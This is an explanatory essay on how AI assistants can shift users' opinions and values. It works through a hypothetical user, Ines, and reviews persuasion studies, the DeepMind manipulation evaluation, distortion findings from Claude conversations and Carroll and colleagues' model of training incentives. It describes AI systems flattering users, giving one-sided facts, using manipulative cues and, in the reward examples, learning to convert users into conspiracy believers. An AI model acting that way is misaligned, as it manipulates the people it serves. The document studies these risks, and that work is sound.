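Values can stay changed for longer when someone sets out to change them. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, done without AI, whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later. A persuasive AI might have equally lasting effects, but in their own experiment Rahman and colleagues tested a conversation that was not meant to change values.

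### Conversations without instructions to persuade

In most of the experiments that found large effects, someone had told the model what to argue for. Ines's assistant had no such instruction, so it matters how much a model influences people without one.

Models almost always use persuasive techniques, at least on a broad definition. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations that began with questions from Reddit forums and checked the models' replies for 40 techniques. Of 7,657 replies from models with no instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one, compared with 63.4% of people's replies to the same questions.

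The most common technique, an appeal to logic, appeared in 69% of the models' replies. An assistant usually appeals to logic when it explains its advice, so these numbers don't mean that almost every reply is manipulative. Framing, which appeared in 34%, is closer to what went wrong in variant B. In conversations about mental health, 53% of replies contained encouragement. But other models played the users, so we can't tell from the audit whether these techniques change people's minds.

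In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for around ten minutes. With some, the model took the position that feminism had gone too far, and with others that it hadn't gone far enough. A third group talked with a model that had no assigned position, and a control group recorded their own views without talking to a model. People moved towards whichever position the model took, and moved further when it favoured feminism. Those who talked with the model that had no assigned position also became more favourable to feminism. Frantzi and colleagues think the model's training had given it a leaning of its own.

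*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found that conversations in which the model only gave information had no detectable effect on political views. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to look for. Telling the model to argue for a side greatly increased its influence.

These results may be compatible, because a model has more chances to reveal a leaning in ten minutes of talk about whether feminism has gone too far than in answering a request for information. Ines asked the assistant to talk an offer through with her, which is closer to the first case. But her case also depends on which way the model leans, and we can't infer that from a study of feminism. The shift towards personal focus in the study by Rahman and colleagues is better evidence of this, and suggests a mild push towards taking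 the job.

### Why conversations persuade

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that dialogues with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The result was encouraging because it suggested that people give up even stubborn beliefs when someone patiently responds to their reasons.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. They became much less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to give only accurate information, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief.

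*Just the Facts* (2026) tests which parts of such a dialogue lower belief in conspiracies. A model that presented facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that tried to persuade. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. When the model's replies were about half as long, the dialogue very probably kept at least half its effect. The effect weakened sharply only when the model could not use evidence and reasoned argument.

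Hackenburg and colleagues also attribute the AI's lead to information. Their models wrote messages of 294 words almost instantly, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written didn't significantly improve the debaters. But when the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the coached debaters tied with them. That limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved. The number of accurate claims alone predicted this less well, so false ones seem to have helped too.

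This makes variant B look like effective persuasion. Ines heard an hour of true claims about salary and promotion, and few about anything else. The compliments may have mattered less. Frantzi and colleagues found no link between flattery and changes of opinion, although flattery did affect how people experienced the conversation. That evidence is limited because nearly every conversation they studied contained some flattery, and a compliment during a debate about feminism differs from being told one is too talented to hesitate.

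If the one-sided facts caused most of the change in Ines's views, telling her about the rents should help more than taking back the praise. The correction in the conspiracy experiments is a hopeful sign, but it addressed an argument for a conspiracy theory, while everything Ines heard was true.

People may be easier to persuade when they think they are talking with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking with a person. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something they don't expect to persuade.

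This can't easily explain the lead that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because their participants didn't know what they were talking to. But Ines knows she is talking to an AI. With a friend, she might have objected that the journey home takes all day, and doing so would have reminded her why she wanted to stay. An assistant could make up for some of this by asking her for the best argument against going.

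### Change over months of use

The longest follow-ups in these studies concern opinions, and they show large effects shrinking over months. The evidence on moral judgments covers two weeks and a few dozen people, and the evidence on values covers about half an hour. Velez and colleagues followed people through eight weeks of repeated use, but they measured attitudes to an economic policy. So there is least evidence about a slow shift in what a user cares about over a year or more of conversations, which is the change that would trouble Ines most.

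The short experiments can't settle this, because small shifts might or might not add up. Suppose each conversation moves someone's values by an amount s, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. After many conversations, the total levels off at

s / (1 − r).

If s is 0.4 points, roughly what Rahman and colleagues measured, the total shift depends on r, the share that lasts from one conversation to the next. If none of it lasts, the total never exceeds 0.4 points, however often the person uses the assistant. With repeated conversations, the total approaches 0.8 points if half lasts and 2 points if four fifths lasts, a large shift on a six-point scale. The near-zero result in the third round suggests that r is small, but it came from a single conversation about a stranger's problem.

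The formula also assumes that every conversation has as strong an effect as the first, and in the same direction. The effect could weaken if people learn to discount an assistant's habits or use it mostly for recipes and spreadsheets, or grow if they come to trust it more, act on its advice and settle into lives that reinforce the new values.

Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations make the effects last or grow. To answer that for values, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different assistants for many months and measure their values several times during that period and again after they stopped using the assistant. Without a comparison group, they couldn't separate the assistant's influence from that of a new job, a new baby or getting older.

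Waiting works better against some kinds of influence than others. The brief shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues found may pass overnight, but an opinion formed in a single conversation can last for weeks. If Ines's values had shifted gradually over a year of conversations, waiting a night would make no difference, because she would still have the changed values in the morning.

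## Whether manipulated change can be told from legitimate change

An assistant needs to know how Ines's new wish came about if it judges the wish by its history, or if it serves her later view except when she was manipulated. Someone therefore has to recognise whether the change was manipulated or legitimate. That could be Ines, during the conversation or afterwards, or an observer with the transcript, including the assistant rereading its own replies.

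### What people notice at the time

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether people notice a slanted AI while it helps them write. In their two experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays in an app that worked like an ordinary word processor (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour such tests, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the model's arguments, then wrote without help. On a five-point scale, the people who saw suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. They also moved further than the people who read the list, so the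 arguments alone don't explain the whole shift. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions never accepted one, and their opinions shifted too.

Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who then saw slanted suggestions from GPT-4 moved from their earlier position towards the view the suggestions favoured, while the control group didn't move.

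Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the participants who had the AI's help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift, according to senior researcher Mor Naaman in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

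*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by the same group that had similar results. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

The researchers don't know why this happens. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, work out what they think from their own words, or find the slanted arguments easier to recall. If either of the first two explanations is right, drafting a resignation letter just to see how it looks could make Ines keener to resign. An assistant could guard against that by also drafting a letter that turns the offer down.

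These experiments measured only short-term effects, and the researchers had told the models which side to take. But people also seem to be poor judges of milder influence. Rahman and colleagues instructed their models not to steer anyone, and found that users' perceptions of the conversation didn't predict how far their values shifted.

Warnings do work in some settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which people classified tissue samples from imaginary patients with the help of a biased AI. They adopted less of its bias if they had heard that it could be wrong. A wary person can look at a tissue sample again, but someone who hears that a writing tool favours standardised tests has nothing similar to check. Ines's decision involves both kinds of question, since she can check the rents abroad but can't look up how much her career should matter to her. A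 general notice that the assistant may be biased probably wouldn't help her much, and a list of rents would help more.

An unnoticed change isn't necessarily bad. People often forget where they picked up a sound argument, and someone who learned about standardised tests from a fair-minded teacher might also deny that the teacher had influenced her. The experiments show that Ines's sense of having made up her own mind is weak evidence that she did, but she may still have been right to change it.

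### What people recognise afterwards

With more time, Ines might see what she missed. *Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had a Claude model grade the conversations for three kinds of distortion. In reality distortion, a person's beliefs about the world become less accurate. In value judgment distortion, her judgments about what matters stop reflecting her own values. In action distortion, her actions go against those values.

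Anthropic's summary of the research illustrates all three with someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give her false ideas about her suitability for other roles. She might start to weigh job titles and pay above things she really cares about, such as creative fulfilment. Or she might send a cover letter Claude drafted that stresses qualifications she isn't confident in and leaves out what motivates her.

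A transcript seldom reveals what someone values or what she did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. For values and actions, a conversation had this potential if the user handed Claude a moral judgment or a decision involving her values. Doctors have similar potential to distort, because they control patients' access to medicines and shape how patients understand their own illness. Whether they do harm depends on how they use that position. The figures for potential below therefore count conversations that could lead to distortion, not people whom Claude misled. The last column covers conversations in which the user's own words suggested that distortion had happened.

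| | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column can exceed the first because the researchers looked for these signs wherever the potential was at least moderate. Mild potential was far more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about education and careers, and Ines's conversation is about both topics.

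The grades are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human grader's, but the scale has only four levels, so a grader could confuse mild with moderate and still meet that standard.

Some users recognised afterwards that something had gone wrong. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write, and many quickly regretted it. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". "It wasn't me" is better evidence of distortion than regret alone, because people also regret honest messages that end in a quarrel.

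In another group of about 50, people had come to believe conspiracy theories and other falsehoods that Claude had confirmed. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most of them still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

Users' ratings follow the same pattern. The researchers also graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users' actions or value judgments had actually become distorted, but it stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

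The researchers often identified distorted actions by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The ratings therefore don't show that people can detect distorted actions but not distorted beliefs. Identifying cases by regret also misses users who acted against their values and never realised it. Many who did realise it probably never went back to the chat to say so, which is why the researchers treat their figures as a lower bound.

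Regret is therefore useful evidence when someone expresses it, but its absence means little. This matters most for values. The researchers found no clear case of value judgment distortion in the 1.5 million conversations, but they warn that this does not prove none occurred. They compare such distortion to losing oneself in a relationship and recognising it only years later.

Most of these users had also asked for what they got. They wrote "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and rarely pushed back on the answer. Claude mostly did what they asked and didn't press them in any direction. This makes it harder to say who was responsible, because adults may reasonably choose to defer to someone else. *Who's in Charge?* doesn't count deference as harmful unless it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't fit the person's values.

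### What an observer can see in the transcript

Perhaps an outsider could identify manipulation by its methods, whatever the user thinks of it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how closely the methods correlate with the results. Their experiments involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements.

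Some participants talked with a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked with a version that had the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate, and that wasn't supposed to deceive anyone. A third group read cards with arguments mostly for one side.

The researchers then measured how often the model's replies contained any of eight manipulative cues and, separately, how often participants changed their beliefs or acted on them. The cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attacks on an out-group, attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. The table gives the results for public policy. The second column covers participants who initially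 opposed the side that the model or the cards favoured.

| | Replies with a manipulative cue | People who switched sides |
|---|---|---|
| Model with instructions to manipulate | 30.3% | 49% |
| Model with only the hidden goal | 8.8% | 46% |
| One-sided cards | – | 31% |

The first version used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the second but persuaded only slightly more people, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. An observer who counted cues would have considered the first version much more dangerous.

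The two measures may be more closely related elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions on four outcomes in each of the three domains, and the version told to manipulate had a significantly larger effect in three of the twelve comparisons. It did more to strengthen people's existing leanings about investments and supplements, and it won over more people who had preferred the other supplement. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so the cues may not explain those differences.

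Among the individual cues, attacks on an out-group and attempts to sow doubt about people's surroundings were associated with more change of belief, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to fear when it is already failing to persuade someone. If so, the users put under the most pressure could be the ones who didn't change their minds.

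Observers also disagree about what counts as a cue. Akbulut and colleagues used an AI model to find cues. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched ordinary people's judgments only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Experts then labelled a small number of the difficult replies. Their agreement with the AI was 0.15, and their agreement with the ordinary people was slightly below zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

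Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms, because serious manipulation is rare. Suppose it occurs in one conversation in a thousand, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of conversations with it and 95% of those without it. In a million conversations, the detector would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. An assistant could reasonably respond to such an alarm by adding some facts about the other side, which does no harm if the alarm is false, but not by refusing to write someone's letter.

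The people in the conversations could hardly tell the two versions apart either. Asked whether the model had given them a balanced view of the policy, they gave the version told to manipulate an average of 3.50 out of 5 and the other version 3.70, though both had argued for one side throughout. They rated the two almost equally helpful.

The eight cues don't include flattery or leaving things out. If the assistant in variant B never threatened or hurried Ines, an observer using this list would find nothing wrong with the conversation.

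### How often people change their answers anyway

When someone's view changes during a conversation with an AI, the AI may not be the cause. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, nobody tried to persuade the participants, yet over three to five sessions they departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair of patients 6% to 20% of the time on average. The researchers had shuffled the order and layout so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs.

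A simple before-and-after test could show even more change than that. Suppose everyone gives their usual answer 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time, at random. The chance that two answers from the same person differ is then

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

If a researcher asked these people the question before and after a chat with an AI, 32% would change their answer even if the chat had no effect. If 40% changed, the chat might account for only the extra eight percentage points, and the researcher couldn't tell from the answers alone which people it had influenced.

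Any test of AI influence therefore needs a comparison group that answers the same questions at the same times without the AI's influence. Random changes should affect both groups about equally, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of the AI's effect. The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues has such a group, who wrote without suggestions. In the DeepMind experiments, the comparison group read one-sided cards, so the 31% who switched sides include people the cards persuaded as well as people who would have switched anyway. The experiments can show how much more persuasive the model was than the cards, but not the model's total influence. *Who's in Charge?* has no comparison group, and people also regret messages they wrote without help.

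A comparison group can show the average effect of such conversations across many people, but not whether this one changed Ines's mind, because nobody can observe how her evening would have gone without it.

The other changes may not all be noise, because some of the people who changed their answers may have been thinking carefully about a close decision. People in the kidney study tended to change their answers more often when the pairs were harder and when they took more of the patients' features into account, and slightly more often when they took longer to answer.

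Keswani and colleagues also built a simple statistical model of each person's priorities in each session. For 147 people, both the answers and the priorities were fairly stable. For 153, both were unstable, and AI models trained on each person's earlier answers mispredicted that person's choices more often, by as much as 16 percentage points. Another 55 people often changed their answers although their priorities stayed much the same, so a new answer from someone in this group is poor evidence of a new value.

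These were hypothetical decisions about strangers, and no study here measures how often people waver about leaving a job.

### Applying the evidence to variants A, B and C

People are poor judges of what influenced them, but that matters little in variant A. Ines doesn't have to remember why she changed her mind, because she can point to the clause in the contract. An observer who looked only at the pattern of the conversation might still be suspicious, since she reverses a major plan within an hour and asks an AI to write the letter. She does the same in variant B.

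In variant B, Ines would probably call the conversation balanced and give it a thumbs up. A year later she has no regrets, but most of the people whose false beliefs Claude had confirmed had none either. On the scale from *Who's in Charge?*, the conversation should be rated as having moderate potential for reality distortion, a level that includes giving biased information. But to see the bias, a grader would need to know about the rents and how hard it would be for her to get her old post back, and neither is in the transcript.

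So the most promising check on variant B is still to compare the transcript with what the assistant could have told Ines. A fresh copy of the model, which hadn't spent the hour praising her, might make the comparison more reliably than the copy she talked to. The comparison wouldn't show whether she had also come to care less about her family, and none of the methods described here could reliably detect that in one person.

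Variant C involves no manipulation, so even a perfect detector would find none. But Ines's answer at eleven at night may not be her usual one, and the assistant can find out by asking her again. Suppose she wants to resign only when work has worn her out, which happens on one evening in five, independently of other evenings. The chance that she would say she wants to resign on both of the next two evenings is then 1 in 25. If she did, the assistant would have good reason to think she meant it, unless double shifts had worn her out on both days.

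## What an AI learns when it is trained to satisfy each version

Developers influence which of Ines's views the assistant serves mainly through what they reward in training. A rule that sounds fair can have bad results there, because a system rewarded for satisfying someone may be able to earn more reward by changing that person. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem and used it to compare what a system would do if it perfectly followed each of eight rules.

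### A reward function that changes

Researchers usually use a Markov decision process to describe a system that learns by trial and error. At each step the world is in some state s. The system takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′, and receives a number called the reward, R(s, a, s′). A policy π is a way of choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. For a chatbot, a step might be one reply and the horizon might be one conversation.

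This standard model has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything about the person that affects their ratings, such as values, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

Ines would rate a resignation letter low at eight o'clock and high at nine. In the model, this is a change of θ whether she has read a clause, heard an hour of flattery or come home exhausted. Carroll and colleagues accept that a change of belief may not count as a change of reward. But the methods developers use to learn what people want don't separate preferences from beliefs and moods, so the learned rewards change with all three.

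### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, Bob naturally dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His ratings depend on his current state.

| | Do nothing | Show the content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
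| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. The first exposure scores −100 because he hasn't changed yet, and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H and constant exposure earns −100 + 100(H − 1).

| Horizon | Do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
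| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

When the system plans three or more steps ahead, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Nobody told the system to convert him, and in his natural state he objects to being shown conspiracy content, even if he were to become a believer.

Carroll and colleagues argue that, even if the ratings are right, the result gives Bob far more of what he wants only on the assumption that a point from one version of him is worth the same as a point from the other. Pettigrew's weighted average relies on the same questionable assumption. The ratings would also be open to strategic voting. If the natural Bob knew how the system would use his rating, he could change his −100 to −10,000. The other Bob could then raise his own number, and so on without end.

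Adding up ratings can fail even when both versions of a person agree. In another of the paper's examples, someone first rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, he rates being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both versions prefer being left alone. But over two steps, leaving him alone earns the system 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing him and then stopping earns it 0 + 25 = 25, because he gives higher ratings once influenced.

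### Defining an incentive to influence

Saying that a system influenced Bob requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. The way θ develops under that policy is the inaction baseline. A policy influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ under π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ under inaction),

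where P gives the probability of each course that θ might take. A training rule creates an incentive to influence if every policy that scores best under it influences the person in this sense.

This definition doesn't require the system to intend or understand the change. If the highest-scoring way of answering questions made people more ambitious, the rule would count as creating an incentive to influence them, even if ambition had no effect on the score.

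### Eight rules compared

Let R(t, θ) be the reward that the person in state θ would give to what happens at step t. The person is in state θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end, and Σ is the sum over all steps. Let pₜ(θ) be the probability that the person would be in state θ at step t if the system did nothing, and let E_θ(π) be the expected total reward that the person in state θ would give policy π.

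| Rule | What the system maximises or must satisfy | Motivation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(t, θₜ) | Each moment matters to the person living through it | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Σ R(t, θ_H) | People judge better in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Σ R(t, θ₀) | Changing people's ratings later can't raise the score | Locks people in, and can still change them |
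| Natural-shifts reward | Σ Σ_θ pₜ(θ) × R(t, θ) | People also develop without AI | Doesn't aim to improve on that development, and can still change people |
| Constrained reward | Σ R(t, θₜ), using only policies that don't influence θ | Rules out influence altogether | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(t, θₜ) at the current step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to profit from changing people | Keeps influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
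| Privileged reward | Σ R(t, θ\*) for one chosen state θ\* | One state is the right judge | Someone has to choose θ\*, and the system may lead people away from it |
| Every-self rule | E_θ(π) ≥ E_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ | No version of the person is worse off | Often allows only inaction |

Real-time reward is the formal version of serving the user's current view, and initial reward is the formal version of serving the earlier view. Coherent extrapolated volition is a kind of privileged reward in which θ\* is an idealised state that nobody will ever reach.

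Final reward resembles relying on later approval, and it gives the system even more freedom than real-time reward. Converting Bob increases the system's reward at a horizon of one step, because by the time his opinion is scored he is a conspiracy theorist who rates the exposure at 100. In variant B, a system trained on what Ines says after a year would receive the maximum reward for the flattery.

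### Initial reward and lock-in

If Bob starts in his natural state, a system that uses his initial ratings leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his reward function, the best policy under that function is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he later lost interest by chance, the system would influence him to become interested again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every few months might not help, because the system would have kept him in the state in which he asks for more. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the wishes of a user called Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

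The paper also gives a more playful example based on the video game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person enjoys a task more each time they do it, and at first enjoys only delivering the finished soups. A robot trained on initial reward would stop them from carrying even one onion, even when that would help the team, because they might come to enjoy it. A robot trained on real-time reward would instead block the plates until the person gave up and carried onions. Each soup takes three onions and only one plate, so someone who likes carrying onions has more chances to enjoy themselves.

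An assistant trained on the eight o'clock ratings might treat Ines as the first robot treats its partner. At eight she gives resigning a low rating because she doesn't know about the clause in the contract. If the assistant pointed it out, she would resign, so the assistant would score better by keeping quiet. To prevent this, developers would have to correct the ratings for false beliefs before using them.

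Lock-in can also affect whole groups. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and a language model that learn from one another's beliefs and so unknowingly count the same evidence twice. If this loop amplifies itself, the group becomes permanently confident of something false. With 101 participants, this happens as long as people and the model each discount the other's reported beliefs by less than a factor of ten. The paper acknowledges that other forces pull the group away from lock-in and that their interaction with the loop is an open question. Here the group locks in a shared belief, which can happen without a training rule that rewards that belief.

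### The poet

A system that counts only a person's initial wishes can still have a reason to change the person. Carroll and colleagues show this with a version of Parfit's lost ambition to be a poet. Derek wants above all to write poetry, even if it won't make him happy, but he doesn't get started on his own. An AI assistant could motivate him, but if it does, he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it.

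Under initial reward, the assistant should get Derek writing and keep him writing for good, because he would rate that highly at the start. But doing so changes what he wants, and once he is living as a poet, he rates each step at −10. That rating could be lowered to make his life as miserable as you like without changing the best policy.

Derek's distaste for poetry is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted, but an assistant can also change what a user wants as a means of satisfying the original want. In another example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can satisfy his original wish by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two and is dissatisfied with that amount.

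The same holds for privileged reward, since the best way to satisfy any fixed θ\* may be to move the person away from it.

### Removing the incentive instead

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), by researchers at Oxford and DeepMind, tries to avoid specifying which preferences are desirable. It treats a user's preferences as "delicate state", meaning part of the world that is hard to define a reward for and easy to manipulate. The system gets credit only for effects on its reward that don't come from changing those preferences. For example, a film recommender would get credit for finding films that suit a person's existing taste, but not for changing that taste.

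A system trained this way has no incentive to control people's preferences, though it may still change them by accident. Carroll and colleagues think these accidental changes matter, and point out that the simulated recommender in the 2022 paper doesn't appear to meet the condition under which they would be harmless. Natural-shifts reward, which they compare to this approach, has the same weakness. Without an assistant, Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet, so natural-shifts reward scores everything by that wish and the assistant pushes him into poetry.

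Constrained reward closes this gap by banning all influence on users, including Bob and Derek. But the ban also covers helpful influence, so Ines's assistant could tell her about the clause only if she would have found it anyway.

### Long and short horizons

Bob's system converts him only if it looks at least three steps ahead, which might suggest training systems on short horizons. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports the worry about long ones. It covers cases with two reward functions, θ_A before the influence and θ_B after it. Nothing happens by chance, only a particular action in a state the system can reach turns θ_A into θ_B, and there is no way back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the very long run, starting from state s and cognitive state θ:

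r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (h → ∞) of (total real-time reward over h steps) / h.

Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the influence. The theorem says that if there is a policy π for which

r̄(π, s′, θ_B) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_A) > ε,

where ε is positive and the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never influences the person, then real-time reward creates an incentive to influence at every sufficiently long horizon.

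If the changed person would give even slightly higher ratings on average, influencing them eventually raises the total rating, however large the loss at the start. Bringing about the change takes a fixed number of steps, so the loss is fixed, while the gain keeps growing. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the arithmetic is similar. Over H steps, constant exposure scores 90H − 200 more than doing nothing, so it does worse at two steps and better from three onwards.

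Short horizons also cause problems, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait. A user briefly enjoys a misleading headline, then becomes disillusioned and rates later recommendations lower. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step chooses the clickbait, while one with a longer horizon accounts for the later loss of trust and chooses ordinary news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender with a longer horizon might also learn to addict people.

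A longer horizon reveals only harms that eventually affect the ratings. It would help in variant C, where Ines regrets the letter by the next afternoon, but in variant B she never regrets the move, so it would only increase the reward for flattering her.

It isn't always obvious how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. It chose one video at a time, but the prediction took later videos into account. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, it approaches the best long-horizon policy, provided that its predictions are accurate enough. Similarly, a chatbot that picked the reply most likely to keep a subscriber for another year would choose one reply at a time but still optimize for a long-term result. No horizon length is safe in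 general, and Carroll and colleagues construct an artificial case in which influencing the user is worthwhile at every odd horizon and at no even one.

### A veto for every self

The every-self rule lets the system act only if every version of the person the system could bring about would rate its policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. The rule extends Pettigrew's requirement that people approve of a nudge both before and after it.

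Training an AI to satisfy each version of a user works when the versions agree on something. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The Taylor who becomes a cook prefers cooking and the one who becomes a teacher prefers teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. So the assistant may encourage either career.

With Bob, the natural version vetoes the conspiracy content, and the system does nothing. That seems right, but the rule also gives a veto to versions that only manipulation could produce. If an assistant could turn Ines into someone who hated all advice, that version of Ines could forbid it to mention the clause. The more ways a system can change people, the more versions it must satisfy, so a highly persuasive assistant might be allowed to do almost nothing. Restricting the veto to versions that Ines could reach by legitimate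 means would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which means are legitimate. Kanwal and Tran also conclude that the rule needs a further standard for judging how preferences change.

### The same numbers for a trainer and a manipulator

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Once energetic, she even wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired.

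Many people would leave Bob alone but would want the trainer to nudge Diana. Any rule based only on the states, actions and ratings must treat them alike, because they are identical in the model. Real-time reward leads the AI to push both of them, while the every-self rule leads it to push neither, so Diana stays inactive. One could say the same about a tutor whose pupil dreads the first Latin lesson but comes to love the language.

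One objection is that the model leaves out what matters, such as whether the system deceived Bob. Developers could add that to the description of the state and penalise deception. Carroll and colleagues accept that the example depends partly on missing information, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant. They also point out that the model gives people no direct way to say how they want to change. If it did, Diana could approve of nudges as a way to become energetic, and Bob could object to how the system converted him.

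These additions would help, but they again raise the questions about manipulation and endorsement that a training rule seemed to avoid. In variants A and B, Ines might give the letter the same two ratings, low at eight and high at nine. A system trained only on those ratings can't learn to treat the variants differently.

### How well the model fits real training

The definitions of influence depend on an inaction policy, and it is often unclear what counts as inaction. A recommender has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction because they expect a feed ranked by users' votes to show it, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If Ines's assistant had done nothing, she might have read the contract alone, called a friend or asked another chatbot. Designers could choose another baseline, as Kanwal and Tran suggest, but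 the measured influence would then depend on that choice.

The model also assumes that developers already know every reward function and how each action changes the person, which real developers would have to estimate. Carroll and colleagues think this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the rules conflict even without uncertainty.

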